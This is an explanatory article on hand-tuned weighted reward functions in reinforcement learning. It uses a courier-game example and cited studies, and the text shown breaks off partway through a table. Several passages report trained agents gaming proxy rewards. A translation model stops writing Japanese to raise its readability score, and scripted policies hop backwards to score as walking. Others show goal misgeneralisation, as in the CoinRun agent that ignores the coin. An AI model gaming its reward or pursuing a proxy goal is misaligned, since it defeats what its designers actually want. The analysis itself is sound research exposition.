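# Hand-weighted reward functions: why tuned weights go stale when the environment changes, and what this shows about proxy objectives

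## How a reward is built from weighted components

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions and learns which ones earn more of a numerical signal, the reward. Someone has to write the rule that produces the reward. A common method is to choose a few measurable quantities, such as distance covered, time used, damage taken and energy spent, multiply each by a number called a weight, and add the results. In a hand-weighted reward function, a person chooses the weights, usually by adjusting them until the trained program behaves well.

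Weights chosen this way fit the setting in which the designer tuned them. When a game studio adds levels, or a robot leaves the simulator for a real floor, the same weights can go stale and start to produce behaviour that nobody wanted. Hand-weighted rewards are an example of the general difficulty of optimising a proxy, meaning a measurable stand-in for what someone wants. They are simple enough that arithmetic can show when and why the proxy fails.

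### Agents, runs and returns

The *agent* learns and chooses actions. The *environment* is everything outside the agent that determines what those actions lead to. In a video game, this is the level layout, the physics, the enemies and the starting position. At each step, the agent observes the state of the environment, acts, and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. A *run* (also called an "episode" or "trajectory") is one pass from a starting state to the end, and its *return* is the sum of the rewards along the way.

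The same policy can get different returns on different runs, because the starting state, the environment or the policy itself may be random. Learning algorithms therefore try to maximize the average return, called the expected return. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes how many of them alternate between estimating a policy's return from experience and moving to a policy that should get more.

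One example is a video game courier, an agent that has to carry a parcel across a level full of hazards. Level A has three routes across.

| Crossing | Time | Hits taken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | 40 s | 0 |
| Brisk | 30 s | 1 |
| Reckless | 20 s | 4 |

The designer wants the fastest run with at most 2 hits. On level A that is the brisk one.

### The weighted sum

At each step the reward code measures k quantities, the *components*, and computes

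r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

where f₁ to fₖ are the components and w₁ to wₖ the weights. A positive weight rewards a component and a negative one penalises it. The result is the *designed reward*, the signal on which the agent trains.

The weighted reward for the simulated walker in Gym-MuJoCo, a set of physics test environments, has three components, according to the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025): survival, forward movement and a penalty for control effort. *HLO-AMP* (2026), a method for training a legged robot to move around and handle objects, uses eleven. Progress on the task has a weight of +10, and the robot earns a bonus of 5 for every step it stays in play. Contact forces above 6,000 newtons have a weight of −10, foot slip −0.5, and squared joint torque −0.0005. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025)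 reports that rewards for humanoid robots have often had 20 or more terms, which makes tuning difficult. The paper's own reward has fewer than ten.

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, give the usual reasons for adding the components together rather than combining them some other way. Linear rewards are easier to compute with and easier for a person to read, and they are generally sufficient because a designer can put any nonlinearity inside a component. For example, the robot's contact penalty applies only above a threshold.

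The sum has a further property on which most of the reasoning about weights depends. Add up the reward over a whole run and regroup the terms by component: the return is w₁ times the sum of f₁ over the run, plus w₂ times the sum of f₂, and so on. Averaging over runs leaves this form intact, because the weights are constants and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. So the score of a policy π is

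J(π) = w₁F₁(π) + w₂F₂(π) + … + wₖFₖ(π)

where Fᵢ(π) is the expected sum of component i over a run under π. These are the policy's *component totals*. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, make the same move when they pull the weights out of the expectation and keep only the average component counts. (Many algorithms discount, that is, they count later rewards for somewhat less. The totals are then discounted sums, and the formula still holds.)

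Two policies with the same component totals get the same score, however different their behavior looks. Once the designer has fixed the weights, the environment affects the score only through those totals.

Suppose the courier's reward is minus the time in seconds, minus w times the number of hits. The brisk crossing then scores −30 − w and the reckless one −20 − 4w. A courier that chose between them by coin toss would average 25 seconds and 2.5 hits, for an average score of −25 − 2.5w, halfway between the two. A mix of crossings can never score higher than the best crossing in it, so we only need to compare the three pure crossings.

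People who write rewards often overlook how they add up over time. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, write rewards for a small grid game. The agent's goal is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and food and water are in different corners. Participants set one number for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Most (83%) reasoned about how good each situation was to be in, and only 30% remarked on how rewards add up. One participant gave +0.3 for every step spent hungry but not thirsty, seeing this as a middling state on the way to the good one. Under that reward, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever.

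*Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025), a study of simulated arm movements, reports that smaller weights on a success bonus worked better in a task where the agent could earn the bonus many times per trial. The paper's hypothesis is that this happened because the repeated bonuses added up to a larger total.

### Goal, reward and metric

The intended goal, the designed reward and the metric are easy to confuse. The *intended goal* is what the designer wants the agent to achieve, whether or not anyone has written it down. The *designed reward* is the formula the agent trains on. The *metric* is whatever the designer uses to judge the trained agent, which may be a success rate or an opinion formed by watching it.

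*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of methods for designing rewards, distinguishes the goal, the reward and the metric using the example of a robot and a cube. The goal is to pick up the cube and hold it at a target height for two seconds. The reward is the sum of three components, for reaching the cube, lifting it and keeping hold of it. The metric is the share of attempts that end in a successful two-second hold. The paper traces the distinction to Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), who separated the reward that an agent learns to maximise from the "fitness" by which its designer judges the outcome.

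Metrics of this kind are often sparse, as Booth and colleagues explain, with a value of 1 for success and 0 for everything else. An agent trained directly on such a metric has nothing to learn from if it never succeeds, because every attempt scores zero. Designers therefore write denser rewards that give the agent feedback along the way.

A metric can also be a poor measure of the goal. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* examines the walking and crawling tasks of HumanoidBench, a set of tests for simulated humanoid robots, using the benchmark's own hand-written reward as the metric. Of 67 learned policies, 9 got more than 75% of that reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural, though there were only two raters, both of whom also wrote the paper. Two scripted policies reached comparable values by hopping while facing backwards and by rocking in place, which few people would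 call walking.

A designed reward is a proxy for the goal unless it ranks all behaviour exactly as the goal does. The courier's reward is a proxy because it deducts the same amount for every hit, while the goal allows up to 2 hits and considers only speed within that limit.

### The tuning loop

Designers mostly find weights by trial and error. They write a reward, train an agent on it, watch what the agent does, adjust the reward, and train again until they are satisfied with the result. They may add or drop a component, but often they only change a weight. Each round requires a training run, so the speed of training limits how many weights a designer can try. Seo and colleagues emphasize that they cut a humanoid's training to 15 minutes on a single graphics card, when several hours is the norm, and they list faster sweeps over settings as one benefit of a reward with few components.

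Two surveys suggest that designing rewards by trial and error is common. In a 2021 preprint, Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to autonomous driving. All eight author teams who described how they designed their rewards had set up a linear reward, then tuned the weights or revised the components by trial and error until the agent learned a satisfactory policy. In 13 of the 19 papers, the reward also included *shaping terms*, components that guide learning but do not measure an outcome anyone wants for itself, such as a bonus for staying near the centre of the lane. The journal version, *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023), gives the same count. Booth and colleagues (2023) asked 24 expert practitioners about their most recent reward function, and 92% said they had designed it by trial and error.

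Both samples are small, and the driving sample includes only the eight teams that chose to answer. Still, the answers are so one-sided that a larger survey would need very different results to change the conclusion. The same researchers have doubts about the practice, partly because it can fit a reward to one particular learning algorithm.

Papers from 2025 and 2026 also describe reward design by trial and error, but they add no new data on how many practitioners work this way. Shi and Knox write that even experts commonly arrive at rewards by trial and error, citing these two surveys. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* calls unstructured trial and error the prevailing approach in its field, the simulation of human movement at a computer.

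Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, measured how much work it takes to adjust the weights. They asked 11 practitioners, all with a master's degree or a doctorate, to set the eight weights of Lunar Lander, a standard test problem in which a small craft must touch down between two flags. Because training an agent after each change would have taken too long, participants saw pairs of video clips in which an expert had marked the better landing. After every change, they could check whether their weights gave that landing the higher return. The five participants who saw only the returns adjusted the weights 50 times on average. The six who also saw a score for overall agreement with the expert averaged 44 adjustments.

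Agents trained on the first group's final weights landed on the pad in 20% of tests, compared with 63% for the second group. The groups had only five and six people, so the exact figures mean little. But although the people in the first group had experience, clips with the right answers marked, and about fifty attempts each, most of the landings still missed the pad.

As of 2026, in a growning number of systems, a language model rather than a person writes the reward code and revises it after each training run. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reimplements 14 published methods, most of which work this way. It reports that most of the generated rewards are still weighted sums and that later rounds mainly tune the coefficients.

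### Tuning the courier on level A

The courier's designer has fixed the weight on time at −1, so that scores are measured in seconds, and still has to choose w, the deduction per hit. A first guess might be w = 1. After training, the courier charges through the level and takes 4 hits. The designer decides that the deduction is too small and tries w = 12. The courier now takes no hits but crosses in 40 seconds, which is slower than it needs to be. A third attempt with w = 4 produces the brisk crossing, and the designer stops there.

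| Crossing | Score at w = 1 | Score at w = 4 | Score at w = 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful (40 s, 0 hits) | −40 | −40 | −40 |
| Brisk (30 s, 1 hit) | −31 | **−34** | −42 |
| Reckless (20 s, 4 hits) | **−24** | −36 | −68 |

(The highest score in a column marks the crossing that a fully trained courier will use, if it uses the one the designer wants or not; at w = 12 that is the careful one.)

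Other values of w would also have worked. The brisk crossing beats the careful one when −30 − w > −40, so w must be below 10. It beats the reckless one when −30 − w > −20 − 4w, which simplifies to 3w > 10, so w must be above 3.33. The interval from 3.33 to 10 is the *working range* of the weight on level A, the set of weights for which the best policy under the designed reward is the intended one, here the brisk crossing.

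Real working ranges can also be wide. In the arm-movement study, any bonus weight between 0.125 and 1 gave good performance and plausible movement in the tracking task, and the paper concludes that designers do not need to find one exact set of weights. A wide range makes the loop practical, because a designer can land inside it after a few rounds without knowing where its edges are. On level A, w = 4 and w = 9 produce the same courier behaviour, so the designer cannot tell from that behaviour which value is closer to an edge.

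## What a weight says, and when it can go out of date

### A weight as an exchange rate

The courier's final weights, 4 points off per hit and 1 per second, set an exchange rate of four seconds per hit. The courier's score therefore rises if a hit saves more than four seconds and falls if it saves less. In general, when a policy adds one unit of component i, its score stays the same if its total of component j changes by −wᵢ/wⱼ.

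People state such rates in ordinary decisions. Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, give the example of accepting a slightly longer journey to an airport in return for more room to extend the airport later.

Only the ratios between weights matter. Doubling both of the courier's weights doubles every policy's score but doesn't change the ranking. Shi and Knox therefore treat a set of n weights as a direction, which takes n − 1 numbers to specify. The legged robot in *HLO-AMP* has eleven weights, so its designers have ten independent ratios to get right.

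The size of a single weight also depends on the units. If the designer measured time in minutes, keeping the same exchange rate would require a weight of −60 on time, with the weight on hits still at −4. The robot's weights on foot slip and squared joint torque differ by a factor of a thousand, but this doesn't show that slip matters more, since the two components have different units and the torque is squared.

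### Why spread matters as well as weight

How much a component can affect the choice of policy depends on its weight multiplied by how much the component differs between the available options. A component that is the same whatever the agent does cannot change which policy scores highest, however large its weight. The crossings of level A differ by up to 20 seconds and 4 hits, so at w = 4 time can change the score by up to 20 points and hits by up to 16. On a level where every route takes 2 or 3 hits, hits could change the score by only 4 points at the same w.

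Developers who train language models on several rewards at once have run into this problem. Many of them use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that has the model write a group of answers to the same prompt and compares them. An answer's *advantage*, which determines how strongly training reinforces it, is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. When there are several rewards, a standard approach is to compute their weighted sum and then normalise it, according to *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026).

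Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) showed in *MO-GRPO* that if the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between one reward and the advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the total's. In the paper's simulation, two equally weighted rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5. The total has a standard deviation of about 5.1, so the correlations are about 0.2 and 0.98. The second reward almost completely determines which answers training reinforces.

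In one experiment, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In an example from the paper, the model had stopped using Japanese characters and rephrased the English instead, which earned a readability score of 0.99. An automated judge preferred the trained model's output to the original model's only 35.6% of the time, but two other models trained the same way beat their originals 66% and 53% of the time.

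*Two is better than one* (2026) reports a similar imbalance between a voting score that lies between 0 and 1 and a measure of the model's certainty, which has a different scale. When the two rewards were combined before normalising, certainty outweighed the voting score in the training signal by roughly a factor of ten.

Dividing the sum by one number doesn't change how the rewards trade off against each other within a group. But the divisor changes from prompt to prompt and depends mostly on the reward with the widest spread. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three rewards in which one contributes about 91% of the variance behind the divisor, though it is nearly unrelated to the other two. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that the division can also erase differences between results. With two answers and two pass-or-fail rewards, if one answer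 fails both tests, the other gets an advantage of 0.71 whether it passes one test or both.

The spreads also change during training. *SAW* (2026) shows that in a tool-use task with equal weights, the correctness reward levels off quickly while the format reward keeps changing. Once all the answers in a group get the same correctness reward, the weight on that reward has no effect on how the answers compare.

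Ichihara and colleagues propose normalising each reward separately before adding them, as do Liu and colleagues. This evens out the rewards' influence, and in the Japanese task the judge now preferred the trained Llama model 68.8% of the time. But it also changes what the weights mean, because each weight now applies to one standard deviation of a reward. The exchange rate between the underlying quantities therefore depends on which answers are in the group.

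Suppose the courier's time and hits are normalised separately and given equal weights. In a group with one careful run and one brisk run, the times differ by 10 seconds and the hits by 1, so one hit counts as much as 10 seconds. In a group with one brisk run and one reckless run, the times again differ by 10 seconds but the hits differ by 3, so one hit counts as much as 3.33 seconds. Hu and colleagues avoid this change in the rate by keeping the weighted sum and changing only the divisor, which they compute from the correlations between rewards.

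Neither kind of normalisation makes behaviour follow the weights closely. Liu and colleagues trained a model on maths problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens (units of text). Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers on AIME, a mathematics competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only when the weight was cut to 0.25. They argue that the model satisfies the length limit first, almost regardless of its weight, because the limit is much easier to satisfy than correctness. When they gave the length reward only for correct answers, lowering its weight had a steadier effect.

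### Importance means little without a range

According to *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, decision analysts usually rescale each attribute so that it runs from the worst available outcome to the best. The attribute's weight then measures the value of going from worst to best, so it has to grow when that range grows.

At four seconds per hit, going from worst to best on level A is worth 20 points for time and 16 for hits. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.56 and 0.44, so time looks more important. If the worst route had 8 hits instead of 4, the weights would be 0.38 and 0.62, and hits would look more important, even though the designer would still count each hit as four seconds.

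A designer who says that avoiding hits is "twice as important" as saving time must also specify the ranges being compared before a reward can use the statement. People tend not to adjust their judgements when the range changes. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, ran two experiments and concluded that people assume their own plausible ranges and are reluctant to revise their weights. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* also found that directly stated importance weights did not change with the range. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* found some adjustment, but less than the theory requires, for both of the methods it tested.

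These experiments were about people's judgements of choices, not reward functions, but a designer who picks weights by how important things feel is making the same kind of judgement. It is safer to ask how many seconds someone would give up to avoid one hit.

### When a weighted sum can represent a goal

That question has a single answer only if the value of avoiding a hit doesn't depend on how the rest of the run goes. The formal condition is *additive independence*, which requires a person to be indifferent between any two gambles that give each attribute, taken separately, the same probability distribution. It is covered in Keeney and Raiffa's standard text, *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, and in courses based on it, such as Panchal's *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*.

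The courier's designer wants the fastest run with at most 2 hits, and fails this test. Consider two gambles:

| Gamble | Half the time | Half the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 20 s, 0 hits | 40 s, 4 hits |
| Second | 20 s, 4 hits | 40 s, 0 hits |

Both gambles average 30 seconds and 2 hits, so every weighted sum of time and hits gives them the same average score. But the designer should prefer the first. Each gamble stays within the hit limit half the time, and when it does, the first takes 20 seconds and the second takes 40.

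A separate penalty for exceeding 2 hits doesn't fix this, because both gambles incur it equally often. The designer would need a component that combines the two quantities, for example one that rewards speed only in runs that stay within the limit. Liu and colleagues' length reward for correct answers is one such component. *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* gives more general formulas for preferences that meet weaker independence conditions, and the additive formula is a special case of these.

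Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a version of this for reinforcement learning in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. They consider rules that rank policies by their totals on several rewards, and show that a single reward computed from the current step alone can reproduce the ranking only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum of the totals. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes maximising one total subject to a minimum on another, judging a policy by its lowest total, and using one reward only to break ties in another.

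They compare the result to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose a group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member gets the same expected utility from both. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

Their theorem is about ranking all policies. Picking out one best policy is far easier, because, as Skalse and Abate note, for any fixed, non-random policy there is a reward that makes it optimal. This is why w = 4 could work on level A. It ranks the brisk crossing first, as the designer wants, but it also ranks the reckless crossing, which breaks the hit limit, above the careful one. If something blocked the brisk route, the courier would take the reckless one.

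The *reward hypothesis*, as Richard Sutton formulated it, is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues work out exactly what this requires. They define a goal as a set of preferences over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and over gambles between histories. This definition does not mention the environment, which only limits which histories can happen.

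A reward computed from the current step can represent such a goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. The first four are the usual ones for expected utility:

- Completeness: any two options can be compared.
- Transitivity: preferences don't run in circles.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if one option ranks between two others, some gamble on those two is exactly as good as it.

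The fifth, which concerns time, is that putting the same step in front of two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) reaches a related result, that without an additivity condition some rational preferences need a multiplier as a second signal alongside the reward.

Constraints can violate independence, as Bowling and colleagues show with a small example. The same happens with the courier if the limit of 2 hits applies to the average over many runs. The reckless crossing breaks the limit, so the brisk one is better. But if each is mixed half and half with the careful crossing, the brisk mixture averages 35 seconds and 0.5 hits, while the reckless mixture averages 30 seconds and exactly 2 hits. The preference reverses because the reckless mixture now meets the limit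 and is faster.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that these axioms exclude some goals. No single reward can express the goal of someone who holds that two outcomes cannot be compared, or that no amount of one makes up for the other.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues start from desired behaviour in a particular environment. In one example, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, and any of the four directions will do. No reward based on the agent's position and move makes those four policies better than all the others. In a smaller example, an agent has two actions and two states, and it should use each action in exactly one state. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal does the same for the two policies that use one action in both states. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a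 suitable reward for a given environment and task, or shows that none exists.

### Stated weights and tuned weights

It is now possible to say when a weight can go out of date. The argument has two premises.

First, a true exchange rate holds in every environment. If the components measure outcomes the designer values for their own sake, the designer's preferences satisfy the conditions for a weighted sum, and the weights match the trades the designer would accept, then the reward ranks every run as the designer would. A new level changes which runs are possible but not how good each one is, so the best policy under the reward is still the one the designer would choose.

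The second premise is that tuning finds a weight that works, which is much less than finding a true exchange rate. In Level A, the brisk crossing saves 10 seconds for its one hit, and the reckless one saves a further 3.33 seconds for each of its three extra hits. Any w between 3.33 and 10 would therefore have satisfied the designer. If the designer does have a fixed exchange rate, success at w = 4 shows only that the rate lies in that range. It doesn't show that a fixed rate exists.

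A weight that goes stale was never a full statement of the goal, because a full statement would have stayed right when the environment changed. The weight may have been the wrong number, a component may have been missing or badly measured, or the goal may not fit a weighted sum. But a tuned weight that keeps working through many new levels isn't necessarily a true exchange rate, since those levels may just happen to involve similar trade-offs.

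Imagine a second studio whose courier needs four seconds of repairs after delivery for every hit it took, and whose designer wants the shortest total time including repairs. This designer also uses w = 4, and on level A the two couriers behave identically. On a later level, both couriers might take six hits to save a minute. The second designer should be pleased, because the repairs take only 24 seconds, but the first designer would count the run as a failure because it exceeds the limit of 2 hits.

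Tuned weights can look strange when read as exchange rates. Knox and colleagues read them this way in nine published rewards for autonomous driving, many of which the designers had tuned by trial and error. They compared a car that stays parked, one that reaches its destination, and one that crashes halfway there. For each reward, they calculated the crash rate at which driving scores no better than staying parked.

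Seven of the nine rewards gave a higher score to crashing halfway through a trip than to staying parked. Even under the strictest of the nine, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver and still be acceptable. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real safety standards don't apply. It is hard to believe that the designers of the other eight would have accepted these trades if asked directly.

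### Contexts and limited learners

One objection is that values differ between contexts. Knox and colleagues make this point about driving, where preferences and culture vary by region, and the people whose interests count vary too. They suggest that ideal reward design might need many reward functions, or a single one that takes the context as an input. If a hit matters more on a level where the parcel is fragile, a designer who raises w for that level is following the goal.

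This is a fair point against the claim that a true exchange rate is one number for all time. It weakens the conclusion less, because a weight that is right only for sturdy parcels leaves out something the designer cares about. But the argument risks becoming empty, since any stale weight could be blamed on some context the reward left out. One way to avoid this is to ask the designer how many seconds a hit is worth before anyone trains an agent on the new level. If the answer has changed, the designer's values depend on context. If the answer is the same and the weight still needs adjusting, the old weight depended on the old level.

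Another objection is that the first premise concerns the best policy under a reward, which a real algorithm may never find. A heavy collision penalty can teach a poor driver that staying still is safest. Knox and colleagues point out that a given collision weight may discourage crashes without discouraging driving, or may discourage both, depending on how well the agent currently drives. The useful weight would therefore generally need to rise as the agent improves. They recommend fixing the true weight as part of the task and treating the lower starting value as temporary help, gradually removed during training.

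The objection is right that, in practice, a designer who knows the exact exchange rate may still have to train with other numbers for a while. But that is no reason to read tuned weights as statements of the goal. A weight that suits a particular learner depends on that learner as well as on the level, so it can go stale when either changes.

### Deriving weights from preferences

If tuning cannot supply a statement of the goal, a designer can try to get one by asking questions. Shi and Knox's August 2026 framework sets out a procedure that does not involve examining a trained agent. The designer lists everything the task should achieve and asks why each item matters. For example, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both serve "minimise time", while "avoid tolls" serves "minimise cost". The designer then chooses a measure for each of these fundamental objectives, such as trip duration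 in seconds or trip cost in dollars.

The next step removes redundant measurements. The designer draws a diagram of which quantities cause which others. A quantity counts as covered if the reward includes it, or if all of its direct causes are covered. An algorithm then finds the cheapest set of measurements that covers everything the designer wants to account for.

The designer sets the weights last, by answering questions about hypothetical outcomes. The courier's designer might choose between a run of 30 seconds with 1 hit and a run of 38 seconds with none. Choosing the faster run means that the designer considers a hit less bad than 8 seconds of delay. If a hit could initially be equivalent to anything from 0 to 16 seconds, four answers that each halve the range narrow it to one second. With more components, each answer rules out part of a many-dimensional region of possible weights,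 and the number of questions needed grows only slightly faster than the number of components.

These questions elicit exchange rates directly, and the invented outcomes don't have to be achievable on any existing level. The resulting weights are therefore much better candidates for true exchange rates than tuned weights are. But Shi and Knox report no experiments, so it remains unknown how well people answer such questions or how agents trained with those weights behave.

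The method also assumes that a weighted sum is the right form, and it cannot detect when that is false. It chooses each question so that some weights remain possible whichever answer the designer gives, so the answers never contradict each other. The courier's designer would give up no time to avoid a first hit but a great deal of time to avoid a third. The procedure would still return a single weight for hits, and that weight would depend on which hits the questions happened to mention.

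Removing redundant measurements can also make the weights depend on the environment again. Suppose this step replaces "hits taken" with a cause that is easier to measure, such as "hazards entered". The weight on hazards then has to account for how many hits a hazard usually causes. If hazards on a new level cause twice as many hits, the weight is wrong, even though the designer's answers about hits still hold.

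## Why the best weights move when levels, physics or content change

When an agent behaves badly on a new level, its reward weights may be stale, it may not have been trained for the new conditions, or it may have learned to pursue something other than its reward. These faults can look the same to someone watching the game, but new weights don't fix the last two.

### Failures with other causes

In the simplest case, the environment changes and nobody retrains the policy. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) describes an agent that drives in the racing game Gran Turismo 7 using the screen image and some readings from its own car. It beat the fastest human lap time in three time trials. But when the researchers changed the game's time of day, which also changed the light and clouds, policies trained at the Monza track could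 no longer complete a lap there. The same policies also did badly in cars with more horsepower than the one they had trained in, though they coped better with slower cars. The reward still gave a fast, clean lap a higher score than a crash, but the policies lacked the skill to earn that score in the new conditions.

*Goal misgeneralisation* is harder to spot, because the agent keeps its skills. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the term for an agent that still acts capably in a new environment but gets little reward because it appears to optimise a different reward. To make "capably" precise, they count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent's behaviour would be more likely if it came from something optimising some reward than if it came from an arbitrary policy.

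Their main experiment uses CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers put the coin in a random place, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

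An agent that ignores the coin still bumps into it on many levels, so its success rate has to be compared with a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023), which repeats the experiment, reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. It adds that this small difference could come entirely from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

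CoinRun's reward has only one component, so it has no relative weights that could go stale. It also scored the test runs correctly, giving 10 for getting the coin and 0 for missing it. The problem was the training levels, where running right and reaching the coin earned the same reward. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the result. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere.

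In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent in a maze used keys to open chests and got a reward only for opening chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though the extra keys gained it nothing. The reward had no component for keys, but a designer who saw this behavior could easily conclude that the weight on keys was too high.

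With stale weights, the agent is good at earning its reward, but the reward favours the wrong behaviour. To check for this, the designer can use the reward to score two runs on the new level, the agent's own and a demonstration of the desired behaviour, played by a human tester if necessary. If the demonstration scores higher, the agent has missed available reward, and the designer should look at the training. If the agent's run scores higher, more training on the same reward will only reinforce the wrong behaviour. The check doesn't identify what is wrong with the reward. For example, the new level may contain a hazard that no component measures, in which case adjusting the existing weights may not help.

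Stale weights often show only after retraining, because an old policy may keep doing what it learned on the old level. A courier that learned the brisk route may keep taking it on a level where its reward now favours the reckless one, and get worse only when the studio retrains it. But an agent that has practised on thousands of varied levels may find the highest-scoring route on a new one straight away, so a fault in the weights can show without retraining.

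### How an environment fixes the working range

The courier's score depends only on its time and its hits, so we can plot each policy as a point on a chart with average hits on one axis and average seconds on the other. On level A, the careful, brisk and reckless crossings are three points, and a policy that mixes them at random falls somewhere in the triangle between them. The designer's choice of w sets a direction on this chart, and the goal of training is to find the point furthest in that direction.

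In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) set out the general version for environments with finitely many states and actions. They describe a policy π by its *occupancy measure* η, which records how often, on average, the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The occupancy measures of all policies form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents, usually in many dimensions. Its corners come from policies that never choose at random. A policy's expected return is a linear function of its occupancy measure, so finding the best policy is a linear programming problem, and at least one corner achieves the maximum.

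The component totals follow directly from the occupancy measure:

Fᵢ(π) = Σ η(s, a) fᵢ(s, a)

where the sum runs over all states s and actions a. Because this formula is linear, it turns the polytope of occupancy measures into another convex polytope, with one dimension per component. For the courier, that is the triangle.

Crossings with the same score lie on a straight line, time + w × hits = constant. If we slide this line towards fewer seconds and fewer hits, the last point of the triangle it touches is the best policy. Which corner that is depends on how the slope of the line compares with the slopes of the triangle's edges, which the level determines and the designer can't choose. On level A, the edge from careful to brisk has a slope of 10 seconds per hit and the edge from brisk to reckless has a slope of 3.33, and these are the two ends of the working range.

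With more components, each corner p still has its own range. It consists of all the weights that satisfy

w₁(F₁(p) − F₁(q)) + … + wₖ(Fₖ(p) − Fₖ(q)) ≥ 0

for every other corner q. Together, these ranges cover all possible weights and meet only at their boundaries. The environment enters through the differences in brackets. Layout, physics and starting positions determine how often a policy can be in each state, so changing them moves the corners, and the boundaries between ranges move too. The designer's weights stay where they were.

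Only differences between policies matter, so some changes to a level are harmless. Adding a corridor that takes 15 seconds on every route leaves the courier's range of w at 3.33 to 10. Doubling the distance and the hazards also leaves it unchanged, because each extra hit still saves the same number of seconds. Tripling both keeps the same range for the brisk crossing, but the courier now takes 3 hits on that crossing, which breaks the designer's limit. The designer now wants the careful crossing, which needs w above 10.

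### Sudden changes in behaviour

Suppose the studio gradually lengthens level A without adding hazards. If every crossing takes s times as long, the working range for the weight runs from 3.33 × s to 10 × s. The designer's weight of 4 falls below this range once s exceeds 1.2. The fully trained courier takes 1 hit on a level 19% longer than the original and 4 hits on one 21% longer.

A designer who monitors only the agent's return would see nothing unusual when this happens. At s = 1.2, the brisk and reckless crossings both score −40, so the best achievable score changes smoothly as the courier switches from one to the other.

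With w = 9, the courier would have kept to the brisk crossing until the level was 2.7 times as long. But w = 9 fails once the level is more than 10% shorter, while w = 4 would still work on a level less than half as long.

Karwowski and colleagues describe the same kind of jump in an example with two states and two actions. They keep the environment fixed and train on rewards at different angles to the true one. When the angle passes a critical value, the best policy jumps from one corner to another. Changing the environment while keeping the reward fixed has the same effect, because the best policy depends on how the reward and the environment lie relative to each other.

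In a level with hundreds of possible routes, many corners may lie close together, and the best policy then changes in smaller steps than the courier's. With continuous actions, as in a robot's joints, part of the boundary may be a smooth curve. Any change in the environment can then shift the best policy slightly, and the width of the working range depends on how large a shift the designer will tolerate.

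### A longer level and a slippery one

Levels B and C each change one thing about level A. Level B is twice as long as level A but has the same hazards. Level C is the same length as level A but slippery, so the courier takes twice as many hits on the same routes.

| Level | Careful | Brisk | Reckless | Working range of w | Best crossing at w = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40 s, 0 hits | 30 s, 1 hit | 20 s, 4 hits | 3.33 to 10 | Brisk |
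| B | 80 s, 0 hits | 60 s, 1 hit | 40 s, 4 hits | 6.67 to 20 | Reckless |
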